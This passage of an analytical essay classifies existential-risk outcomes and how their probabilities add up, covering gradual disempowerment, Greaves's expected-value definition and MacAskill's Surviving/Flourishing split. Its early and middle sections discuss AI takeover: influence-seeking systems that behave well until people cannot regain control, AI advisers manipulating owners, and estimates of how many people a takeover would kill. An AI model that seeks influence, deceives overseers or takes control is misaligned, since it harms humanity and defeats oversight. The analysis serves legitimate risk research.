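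Some scenarios fit both of Kasirzadeh's types. In Christiano's second story, training produces some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, and they behave well while that is the best way to gain it. Society comes to depend on them over many years. Then a war or natural disaster causes a few automated systems to fail, more failures follow, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because people can no longer recover control. The build-up is accumulative, but the ending is much closer to an AI takeover. A commenter on the essay warns readers not to assume that such stories are peaceful, since any effective army by then would consist of robots.

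### Four test cases

Suppose a superintelligent machine governs the world kindly and competently. People live long, happy and varied lives, but nobody can ever overrule or dismiss the machine. This is a permanent loss of agency without extinction. It also involves no value erosion, unless governing themselves is a very large part of what people have reason to value.

It's debatable whether this is an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a loss of agency counts as one only if it is extensive enough to curtail humanity's potential, and that judging this requires a view about which kinds of influence matter. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It adds that such AI could increase people's effective control of their situation. That would be true of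 an adviser or manager whom people could replace, but they can't replace the machine in this example. Someone who thinks its rule is a good outcome should leave this future out of a total for existential risk, even though it belongs in a figure for permanent disempowerment.

Grey and Segerie mention a related worry, *ikigai risk*, named after a Japanese word for a purpose in life. If machines did everything better than people could, people might be safe and comfortable but feel that nothing they did mattered. This could happen under the kindly machine, but also in a democracy with full control of its machines, so it isn't a form of agency loss.

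In the second case, people are firmly in control but their values have badly degraded. For example, they might have lost all interest in one another and devote the resources of many galaxies to building identical monuments. This is value erosion without agency loss or extinction, provided that people have collective as well as individual control. If each country hated the monuments but kept building them for fear of falling behind its rivals, people would be unable to steer their civilization, and the case would involve both agency loss and value erosion.

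Whether people have lost agency also depends on why their values changed. If AI systems had manipulated people into wanting monuments and would block any attempt to reconsider, people would only appear to be in control. If people had changed their minds over many generations and could change them again, they would still have their agency.

In the third case, AI systems take control, humanity lives on without any influence, and the last person dies a century later. Both agency loss and extinction apply, because people permanently lose control at the takeover and later die out. Whether value erosion applies depends on what the AI systems do with the future. Under the extinction-first rule, the whole history counts as an extinction.

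As with Bostrom's stagnation class, this requires a cutoff. Greenblatt counts an extinction as a result of an AI takeover only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. He also excludes cases where people could have continued to exist but made an informed decision not to.

In the last case, a clique of a hundred people permanently controls the world through obedient machines, and everyone else has no say. Humanity survives, and whether value erosion occurs depends on how the clique uses its power. It is harder to decide whether "humanity" has lost its agency, because some people are still in control. Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify how influence has to be distributed among people. The clique's world is a clear example of the class if loss of agency means that almost everyone has lost their influence, but it falls outside the class if nobody can have any influence.

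The case would fit more easily into Ord's scheme, where an enforced dystopia can have human rulers. A list with separate entries for disempowerment and permanent tyranny needs to specify which one covers the clique.

| Case | Agency loss | Value erosion | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kindly machine that nobody can overrule | Yes | No, unless self-government is most of what matters | No |
| People in control with badly degraded values | No | Yes | No |
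| A disempowered humanity that dies out after a century | Yes | Depends on what the machines do | Yes |
| A clique that controls everyone else | For nearly everyone | Depends on the clique | No |

### Whether agency loss is a separate class

The first two cases differ in who is in control and in whether the future goes well, so agency loss and value erosion can't be the same outcome. A critic could accept this and still argue that *gradual* disempowerment adds nothing new, because any realistic example would turn out to be misalignment or value erosion under another name. The argument runs roughly as follows:

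1. An aligned AI system does what the people it works for want.
2. People own the companies that use AI and choose the governments that regulate it, so AI systems ultimately work for people.
3. People don't want to lose control of their future.
4. Therefore, if people lose control anyway, either some AI systems are misaligned or people's values have changed.

Christiano's essay somewhat supports this, because he presents both of his stories as results of failing to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the discussion below the essay, he treats some other dangers, such as AI systems locking in bad versions of human values, as different problems.

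The first premise is true if "aligned" means that a system does what its operator asks. This definition doesn't specify who the operator is. Companies, ministries and armies would operate most AI systems, and a system can do what a company asks by helping it evade a law that most people support. A more ambitious definition is that an aligned system brings about what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Under that definition, a harmful loss of control always involves misalignment, but only by definition, and building systems that obey their operators wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

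Wiblin questions the second premise in his interview with Duvenaud. He suggests that if people own all the AI systems, they receive all the profits and shouldn't end up with less income. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly finds it hard to believe that nobody, whether shareholders, taxpayers or corrupt politicians, would get rich and be able to choose what to consume.

This is a strong objection to the idea that everyone would become poor. But people can choose what to consume without being able to steer civilization, and the kindly machine's subjects could consume as much as they liked. Ownership also has to give the owners real control. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in hugely profitable companies and try to use the money to improve the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. (The advisers are misaligned, so a defender of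 the argument could say the example is consistent with it.) And if a few real owners keep both the profits and the power, the result is much like the clique's world, where nearly everyone, but not everyone, loses agency.

The third premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because people can lose something that all of them want to keep. Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to keep a human veto over their automated armies. Suppose also that each country gets a payoff of 8 if both keep the veto and 4 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that country gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each country does better by dropping the veto whatever its rival does, since 10 is more than 8 and 4 is more than 2. An obedient and honest AI adviser would therefore tell each government to drop it. Both governments would follow the advice and get 4, though both would have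 preferred 8.

No system in this example is misaligned, and nobody's values have changed. Duvenaud likewise says in the interview that ordinary competition could produce a race to the bottom even if everyone had their own perfectly aligned AI.

A natural response is that better advisers would also be better at negotiating a treaty. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, someone who co-wrote the original paper takes this possibility seriously. The commenter imagines neighboring states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat as capable as a person. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to make irrevocable threats. States with less sophisticated diplomats might also refuse a complicated agreement to share power, fearing that it would eventually disempower them. The commenter is uncertain, and says the crux is whether collective action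 problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more skeptical. It guesses that futures in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If so, most of the probability in a "gradual disempowerment" class would overlap with these better-known dangers, but a small part would not.

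The example of the two countries is good evidence against the claim that gradual disempowerment is only misalignment. It is weaker evidence against the claim that disempowerment is only value erosion, since the two governments are in much the same position as the company that sells its customers' data because its rivals do. The two classes differ in their outcomes. The process counts as value erosion if the automated armies and companies produce a future with little of value, and as disempowerment if people can't regain their veto. Most futures that follow this process would probably meet both conditions, so figures for the two classes will overlap heavily despite their different definitions.

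### How often takeover would mean extinction

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people on average. A figure for extinction would include every sudden takeover only if AI systems always killed everyone once they had power.

His main reason is that keeping people alive would take an AI little time and few resources. An AI that wanted to expand its industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart, but protecting people while it did so would probably delay it by less than a month. Greenblatt estimates that this would use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even a very weak preference for human survival might therefore be enough for the AI to keep people alive. It might get such a preference from its training, or it might expect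 that others, such as aliens it met later, would reward it for sparing people.

He puts the chance of at least a small motivation at about 85 percent, and the chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough at about 20 percent. It might fail, for example, if several AI systems were racing each other and none could accept the delay. Together, these estimates give a roughly 70 percent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After allowing for the possibility of a stronger motivation, and for AI systems that don't want rapid expansion, he arrives at a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction. He adds 4 percent for systems that actively want to kill people. The fighting during the takeover adds another 5 percent in futures where industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone.

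Greenblatt rounds the total to 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die in a takeover is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. An earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* also put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent.

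The most doubtful part of the estimate is the AI's motivation. A reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance that the AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, compared with Greenblatt's 85 percent. The reader argued that training an AI to care about human beings for their own sake would require a lot to go right, and that if it had, the takeover probably wouldn't have happened. How much the AI would have to give up is also open to interpretation. A billionth of everything within reach might still be several galaxies, and an AI that could always use another galaxy might not sacrifice one for a slight preference.

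Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), disagrees for different reasons. He expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back desperately, so the AI would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths can rise very suddenly. Levin also thinks that a rogue AI might behave irrationally, as present systems sometimes do, and might not calmly calculate what it would lose by leaving people alive. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around half the passengers. The comparison mainly illustrates his view, since crashes have no motives, but his argument about resistance doesn't depend on it.

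Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence leads to extinction or to a tiny number of people living in zoo-like captivity. He gives an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. He says this comes to expected deaths of about 89 percent of people given a takeover. The figure makes sense if the first two groups are the takeovers and about half of people die in the second, because (29 + 4) / 37 is about 0.89. That calculation leaves out any takeover that kills almost nobody, like the one in which the army's machines ignore an order, and including such takeovers would lower the average.

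Greenblatt's 25 percent assumes that a takeover has happened, whereas Levin's 29 percent includes the chance that it doesn't, so the two can't be compared directly. Given a takeover, Levin's figure becomes 29 / 37, or about 78 percent. That is still too high for extinction alone because it includes the outcome in which people survive in the zoo. This outcome belongs under permanent disempowerment, so adding Levin's 29 percent to a separate estimate for that category could count it twice.

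Killing everyone would also be difficult. Researchers writing in Scientific American concluded that an AI that started a nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, since the explosions would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The researchers still considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because someone could probably design a deadlier combination of diseases. These limits matter most for a single attack. An AI that already controlled the world could spend decades looking for survivors, so whether anyone survived a takeover would probably depend more on the AI's motives than on its means of killing.

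Disagreement about how deadly an AI takeover would be mostly moves probability from one class to another. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance of a permanent takeover that ruins humanity's prospects. If such a takeover has a 25 percent chance of causing extinction, which is Greenblatt's figure, the 8 percent divides into 2 percent for extinction and 6 percent for disempowered survivors. If the chance is 75 percent, which is close to Levin's view, it divides into 6 percent for extinction and 2 percent for disempowered survivors. The total is 8 percent either way. An analyst who kept the full 8 percent under "takeover" and also listed the extinctions separately would get a total of 10 percent with Greenblatt's figure and 14 percent with the higher one.

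## Whether one history can contain several existential catastrophes

If an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, one history can contain several. The sum of the events' probabilities is then the expected number of catastrophes, which can be higher than the probability that at least one happens. Counting only the first catastrophe in each history makes the two equal, but a count of events can still leave out a future that loses most of its value through many small steps.

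### Potential, value and expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinctions counted as existential catastrophes, the eruption would be the catastrophe, even though the regime had already done most of the damage. Bostrom defines existential catastrophes by lost potential, so under his definition the catastrophe is the takeover.

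His definition is harder to apply if humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this takeover should count as an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as any other. But if humanity does escape, the loss of potential wasn't permanent. They conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected value*, the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability.

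Greaves considers what else "potential" might mean. It could be the value of the best future that is still possible, but then it might never fall, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore even an extinct humanity. It could also be the expected value if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. That would exclude many cases that worry people, such as permanent dictatorships, which are bad because nobody expects humanity to follow the best course. She concludes that the most useful meaning of "potential" is simply expected value.

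Another option is to classify events by the value actually lost, so that a takeover is an existential catastrophe only if it actually made the future much worse. Greaves finds this reasonable, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom and who is born, and a century later this leads to a permanent dictatorship. Helping the stranger caused an enormous loss, so it seems to be an existential catastrophe. The dictator's takeover caused the same loss, so this history would contain at least two existential catastrophes that share one loss.

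A definition could exclude the road crossing by counting only harm that is part of the event itself. Greaves rejects this because most of the loss from an extinction or a permanent dictatorship is spread over all the later centuries, so the standard examples would no longer qualify. A definition could instead count only losses that were reasonably predictable from the event, but that is already close to defining existential catastrophe by expected value.

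### Greaves's formula

In Greaves's version, an event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by more than a chosen fraction of the amount that immediate, painless extinction would lower it. In symbols:

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

V is value, C is the event in question, and X is humanity's immediate and painless extinction. Greaves suggests setting the threshold fraction, α, at 90 percent but says that 50 percent would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

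Extinction is the baseline because some value doesn't depend on humanity. Suppose the expected value of everything is 120 units, and 20 of those are the happiness of distant aliens who will never meet us. Extinction would leave 20, so humanity's future is worth 100. An event that lowers the total from 120 to 50 destroys 70 percent of the value of humanity's future, which makes it an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent but not if α is 90 percent.

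The formula works only while humanity's future is better than extinction, and Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad. If that future were worse than extinction, the right-hand side would be negative, and even an event that changed nothing would count as a catastrophe. An analyst therefore can't use the formula to count further catastrophes after one that leaves humanity with such a future.

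### A small chance of escape

Greaves tests these definitions on the earlier case of a world dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown, which she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch." Suppose the future was worth 100 units before the takeover, and will be worth 100 if the regime falls and nothing if it doesn't. The takeover lowers the future's expected value from 100 to 1, a loss of 99 percent, so it is an existential catastrophe under either threshold. But the best possible future is still worth 100, so the takeover would not qualify if potential meant the best future still open to humanity.

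If people do overthrow the regime, expected value rises from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an *existential eucatastrophe*, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of one "existential hope." The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, since it may have greatly raised the expected value of the planet's future.

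Greaves suggests describing the whole story as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. This explains why people should have tried so hard to prevent the takeover even though it turned out to do little lasting harm. It also means a history can contain an existential catastrophe and still end well, so the probability of at least one catastrophe can be higher than the probability of a ruined future.

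Her final definition complicates this by requiring the loss to be permanent. She adds the condition to exclude an imagined case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could lower expected value as much as extinction would, but it ends by 2200. Taken strictly, the condition would also exclude a takeover that people later reversed, which is the problem Cotton-Barratt and Ord found in Bostrom's definition. An analyst could avoid this by requiring only that the loss be very likely to last.

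Expected value also depends on what people already expect. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if some great project succeeds, such as building safe superintelligent AI, and 10 if it fails, with extinction at zero:

| Chance of success | Expected value beforehand | Share lost if the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.1 | 90% |
| 50% | 55 | 82% |
| 5% | 14.5 | 31% |

The failed future is worth 10 units in every row. With a threshold of 50 percent, though, failure isn't a catastrophe in the bottom row, because the chance of getting the other 90 units was already small. Greaves makes the general point that if failure is almost certain, success would be a eucatastrophe but failure would not be a catastrophe. A count of catastrophes could therefore be very low in a world with terrible prospects.

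### Finding out about a catastrophe

In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, discussed earlier, only a dictatorship's inner circle knows that the dictatorship is permanent. The public may eventually find out. Whether this discovery counts as a second catastrophe depends on how an analyst calculates "E(V if C)" in the formula.

The usual method is *conditioning*, which means discarding every possible world in which the event doesn't happen and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. Conditioning treats signs of bad news as if they caused it. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, gives the examples of patients who avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely and people who tamper with barometers to prevent storms, even though a low reading is evidence of a storm and not a cause of it.

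*Imaging* is a different way of supposing that something happens. It moves the probability of each world where the event doesn't happen to the most similar worlds where it does. To image on a low barometer reading, an analyst takes each world with a high reading and lowers the needle without changing the weather, so the probability of a storm stays the same.

The same method works for the dictatorship. Imagine 100 possible worlds after the takeover, all equally likely as far as the public can tell. The regime is permanent in 10 of them, which are worth nothing, and temporary in the other 90, which are worth 100 units each. The expected value is therefore 90. The public finds convincing evidence of permanence in 5 of the 10 permanent worlds and in 1 of the 90 temporary worlds, where the regime forged the evidence.

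Conditioning on the discovery leaves only those 6 worlds, and the regime is permanent in 5 of them. Imaging instead moves the probability of the other 5 permanent worlds to permanent worlds with the discovery, and the probability of the other 89 temporary worlds to the world with the forgery.

| | Before | Conditioning on the discovery | Imaging on the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime is permanent | 10% | 83% | 10% |
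| Regime is temporary | 90% | 17% | 90% |
| Expected value | 90 | 17 | 90 |

Conditioning makes the discovery look like an event that destroys 81 percent of expected value. Under imaging, it destroys none, which fits Greaves's view that the discovery is only evidence of an earlier catastrophe. People who found proof of permanence could sensibly infer that the regime was probably permanent, but that inference runs from the evidence back to its cause, and imaging measures only what the discovery would change.

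Greaves borrows imaging from the debate over Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. In the problem, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there. But the predictor has already acted, so your choice can't change what is in the box, and causal decision theorists recommend taking both.

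Hajek (2025) criticizes theories that evaluate "if" statements by the most similar worlds, partly because it is hard to say what counts as similar when the outcome is a matter of chance. He would use conditional chances instead. His criticism is less of a problem for Greaves than for some others, because her version redistributes each discarded world's probability according to the chances of what would follow from the event.

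Imaging still requires a careful description of the event. Suppose that before the takeover the future was worth 100 units. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over," the public's evidence leaves only a 10 percent chance that it is permanent, so the expected loss is 10 percent, but if the event is "a permanent dictatorship takes over," the loss is total. An analyst who used only the first description would find no catastrophe at either the takeover or the discovery, even in a history where humanity lost everything.

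Greaves also considers using objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do, instead of probabilities based on someone's evidence. The chance of recovery would then fall at the takeover whether or not anyone knew about it, and the discovery wouldn't lower it further. But different sciences describe the world at different levels, and it isn't clear which level's chances to use. She slightly prefers evidence-based probabilities. Their main drawback is that a catastrophe everyone already knows about no longer changes expected value, so an analyst has to use the probabilities from just before each event.

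### Two catastrophes and their probabilities

Suppose a regime takes power and has only a small chance of falling, and its secret police then destroy the only group that could have overthrown it. Destroying the group removes a real chance of recovery, which is different from discovering that there was none. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count two existential catastrophes in this history, because the takeover eliminated most of the expected value and the destruction of the resistance eliminated most of what remained.

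Suppose the threshold α is one half and two successive events each destroy 60 percent of the remaining expected value. A future worth 100 units falls to 40 and then to 16. Each event crosses the threshold, so the history contains two existential catastrophes. The losses are 60 and 24 units, for a total of 84. An analyst who counted a loss of 60 units for each event would get 120, more than the original 100.

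The later event qualifies only because the formula compares its loss with the value left at the time. Its 24 units are less than half of the original 100. If an analyst measured every loss against the original value, and nothing restored any value between events, two events could each destroy more than half of it only by leaving a world worse than extinction. Measuring against the remaining value allows any number of catastrophes. Ten that each destroyed 60 percent of what remained would leave about 0.01 percent of the original value.

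Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. A dictatorship destroys most of the remaining expected value in 10 of them, and an engineered pandemic does so in 9. Both counts include the same 4 futures, in which both catastrophes happen. The two probabilities add up to 19 percent, but only 15 percent of the futures contain a catastrophe.

The 19 percent is still meaningful, because it equals the *expected number* of catastrophes. Eleven futures have one catastrophe and 4 have two, for a total of 19 catastrophes in 100 futures, or an average of 0.19. In general:

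sum of the events' probabilities = expected number of catastrophes ≥ P(at least one catastrophe)

A future with three catastrophes adds three to the total number of catastrophes but only one to the number of futures that contain any. The expected number of catastrophes therefore equals the probability of at least one only if no possible future contains more than one. The expected number can also be greater than 1, unlike a probability.

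Counting only the first catastrophe in each history turns the events back into a partition. Suppose that the dictatorship comes first in 3 of the 4 futures with both events, and the pandemic comes first in the other. Dictatorship is then the first catastrophe in 9 futures, the pandemic is the first in 6, and 85 have no catastrophe. Every future belongs to exactly one group, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is 9 + 6 = 15 percent. (If two events could happen at the same moment, the analyst would also need a way to break ties.)

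### Collapse followed by extinction

This first-event rule classifies some histories differently from the earlier rule, which counted every history ending in extinction as an extinction. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 6 of them, civilization collapses with little hope of recovery and never recovers, and in 4 of those 6 the survivors later die out. In another 5, humanity goes extinct without an earlier collapse.

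| Class | By first event | By final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 6 | 2 |
| Extinction | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Each column gives the right total on its own. Adding collapse from the first-event column to extinction from the final-outcome column gives 15, because this counts the 4 mixed histories twice. Adding the other two figures gives 7, because this omits the mixed histories.

Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, favors something like the final-outcome column. A collapse or dystopia that confines humanity to the Earth eventually ends in extinction, which accounts for most of the loss because humanity could otherwise have spread into space and lasted far longer. This explains well where the missing value would have been. But if recovery was already very unlikely after the collapse, most of the *expected* value disappeared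 then, and anyone trying to save it would have had to act before the collapse.

Arepo also points out that calling a collapse "unrecoverable" is a judgment about probability. Suppose the future keeps its full value if civilization recovers and has none if it doesn't. A collapse that leaves a 70 percent chance of recovery destroys 30 percent of expected value, so with a threshold of one half it isn't an existential catastrophe. If humanity then goes extinct, the extinction is the first existential catastrophe. If the collapse leaves only a 30 percent chance of recovery, the collapse is the first and the extinction is the second. A fairly small disagreement about the odds of recovery could therefore change whether a history contains one existential catastrophe or two.

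In the 30 percent case, three in ten collapses end in recovery. Under the first-event rule, these histories still count as collapses because a catastrophic event happened. An analyst who wants the probability of permanent ruin has to remove them before adding up the classes. Arepo notes that civilization might also fall and recover many times, and each fall that destroyed most of the expected value would be another catastrophe.

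A chain like this doesn't always divide into separate events. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that humanity could reach a permanent endpoint during a catastrophe or after it. If the same winter that destroys civilization also kills the last survivors, treating the collapse and the extinction as separate catastrophes serves little purpose.

### When no single step is large enough

Suppose a civilization suffers 45 setbacks, each of which destroys 5 percent of the remaining expected value. They might be small losses of influence to machines or small concessions to competitors. After all 45, about 10 percent of the value is left (0.95^45 ≈ 0.10), but no setback comes close to destroying half of what remained. If each setback is a separate event, this history contains no existential catastrophe. The setbacks would all have to be at least partly unexpected, because expected value already reflects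 any decline that people foresee.

Convergence Analysis argues that the term "existential catastrophe" should cover slow disasters and even cases where nothing looks like a catastrophe. It quotes Ord, who dates a delayed catastrophe, such as one caused by climate change, to the point of no return. That works if some moment makes the disaster nearly unavoidable, but in the example the prospects get slightly worse 45 times and no moment stands out.

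An analyst could group the setbacks into larger events, but the number of catastrophes would then depend on the grouping. Fourteen setbacks together destroy 51 percent of the remaining value. Dividing the first 42 setbacks into three groups of fourteen gives three catastrophes, while treating the entire decline as one event gives one.

Greaves's formula for objective chances avoids this by comparing expected value at two times. An existential catastrophe occurs between them if expected value has fallen by more than the threshold. Expected value falls by about 90 percent across all 45 setbacks, so a catastrophe occurs during that period even though no single setback is a catastrophe. Applying the test once to each whole history gives one yes-or-no answer, and therefore a partition, but it doesn't identify a cause or a date. Someone could date the catastrophe to the fourteenth setback, when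 the total loss passed half, but that setback was no worse than the thirteenth.

### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* series avoids counting events altogether. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) divides the problem into *Surviving*, which means avoiding a future of roughly zero value, and *Flourishing*, the quality of the future if humanity does survive. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) writes this as:

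expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability that nothing by 2100 has practically guaranteed a future of near-zero value. F is the expected value of the future given survival, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. Only about one possible future in 10,000 would be better than that best feasible future. On this scale, extinction is exactly zero, and "near zero" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

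The formula comes from splitting all futures into those in which humanity survives this century and those in which it doesn't. Futures without survival contribute almost nothing to the expected value, so the formula leaves them out. A third factor should cover survival in later centuries, but Forethought omits it, assuming that people today can't affect it. The omission doesn't distort comparisons between actions, but it overstates the total. If S is 80 percent, F is 10 percent, and the chance of surviving later centuries is 90 percent, the expected value is 7.2 percent of the best feasible future instead of 8 percent.

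MacAskill uses the 80 and 10 percent figures to argue that Flourishing deserves more attention. Eliminating every threat to survival would raise the expected value from 8 to 10 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it from 8 to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would add as much expected value as making survival certain.

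The main advantage for classification is that every future counts as either surviving or not surviving, however many disasters it contains. Slow losses also fit, since 45 small setbacks lower F just as one large setback would. Suppose the future starts with an expected value of 8 percent of the best feasible one, and the two 60 percent catastrophes then happen. The expected value falls to about 1.3 percent, which is more than ten times Forethought's cutoff, so this history still counts as surviving. "Not surviving" is therefore much narrower than "existential catastrophe" in Greaves's sense, and an analyst shouldn't use a figure for one as a figure for the other.

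F is an average, so it doesn't show how futures differ. An F of 10 percent could mean that every surviving future is a tenth as good as it could be, or that one in ten is perfect and the others are worth almost nothing. Those situations would require very different policies. The product also doesn't show whether a poor future is a dictatorship, a stagnant society or a universe full of unfeeling machines.

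The two factors can also depend on each other. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. On average, S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that the world is badly run, so F averages only 1.9 percent in the futures saved. Surviving worlds are more often well run, so F averages about 12 percent among them. Multiplying S by that figure gives the correct expected value of 9.6 percent, while multiplying the simple averages gives 8 percent.

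Some outcomes are also hard to place. If an AI kills everyone and fills space with worthless structures, it may take resources that aliens would have used well. Life from Earth would then have made the universe much worse, so the outcome's value wouldn't be near zero, and it would technically count as Surviving. To avoid winning its argument by relabeling AI takeover as a problem of Flourishing, Forethought suggests measuring value for this comparison from a baseline in which a worthless AI takes over.

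Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a similar division to compare actions. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but make every surviving future 5 percent worse. If a surviving future is worth 100 units, preventing extinction gains 1 unit and making the surviving futures worse loses 5, for a net loss of 4. The two effects can be added without double counting. Someone who looked only at the probability of existential catastrophe would still choose the world government.

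A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of that argument, suspects that most ways of locking in a worse future would leave less than 10 percent of the value the future could have had. If so, these lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and reducing existential risk would cover more of what Forethought calls Flourishing.

However, if the cutoff moved that far, the simple product would no longer equal the expected value. Suppose that 20 of 100 futures are worth nothing, 40 are worth 5 percent of the best feasible future, and 40 are worth 15 percent. The expected value is 8 percent. With Forethought's cutoff, 80 futures count as survival, with an average value of 10 percent, and 0.8 × 10 gives the correct 8 percent. If survival required a value of at least 10 percent, only 40 futures would count, with an average of 15 percent, and 0.4 × 15 gives 6 percent. This is 2 percentage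 points too low because it counts the 40 futures worth 5 percent as worth nothing.

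## How probabilities are put on the categories

Most published probabilities of existential catastrophe are judgments, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. People reach them by giving their own opinion, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument, or surveying experts. Only some of these methods make the figures for different outcomes add up to 100 percent. People's answers also depend on which outcomes they are shown, so the total can be too high even when the outcomes don't overlap.

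### What records and models can supply

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, researchers can use the historical and geological record to estimate how often large events occur. But 45 percent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to data, models or formal arguments.

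Even a long record of smaller disasters may be little help in estimating the chance of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses the example of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The deaths per attack follow a *power law*, in which the chance of an attack falls by the same factor each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a chance of 3 in a billion that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only a thousandfold range of deaths, and the extrapolation continues for another factor of 10 million. If the chance fell very slightly faster at higher death tolls, the probability of extinction would be at least 1,000 times lower.

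Researchers can also estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster by breaking it into steps that have happened before. For a pandemic that starts with influenza experiments, some have combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that safety measures then fail. According to Beard and colleagues, two papers used the same simple model and got answers that differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

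*Fault trees*, which engineers use to study how systems fail, trace a disaster back through its possible causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must occur together, and an "or" gate joins causes that would each be enough. Analysts multiply probabilities at "and" gates and add them at "or" gates. Under the two-event rule, simple addition is right only if the causes exclude one another. A *Bayesian network* is a more general diagram that includes the probability of each event given the events leading to it, so it can handle causes that influence each other. Beard and colleagues rated these networks among the best methods, but in 2020 they knew of nobody who had applied one directly to existential risk.

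Other estimates use hardly any evidence about particular hazards. According to the *doomsday argument*, people alive today are unlikely to be among the first few percent of humans who will ever live, so humanity probably won't last enormously longer than it already has. Authors have used versions of it to defend figures as different as a chance below 2.5 percent of dying out within 5,100 years and a 20 percent chance of dying out within a century. The argument concerns only how long humanity lasts, so it can't divide the risk among collapse, tyranny and other outcomes.

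### One person's judgment

In 2002, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame, and the figure covers all four of his classes. He compared the classes only loosely, writing that crunches seemed much less likely than bangs and that shrieks seemed to have "substantial probability." Beard and colleagues think he started from philosophical arguments like the doomsday argument and then adjusted for other evidence.

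Bostrom's 2013 paper describes estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century as fairly typical. This is consistent with the earlier figure, which has no time limit. But both sources he cites cover only extinction. One is an informal poll of experts, whose median answer was a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The other is the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year to decide how much weight to give future costs. Over a century, that is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. If these figures are right, total existential risk must be higher.

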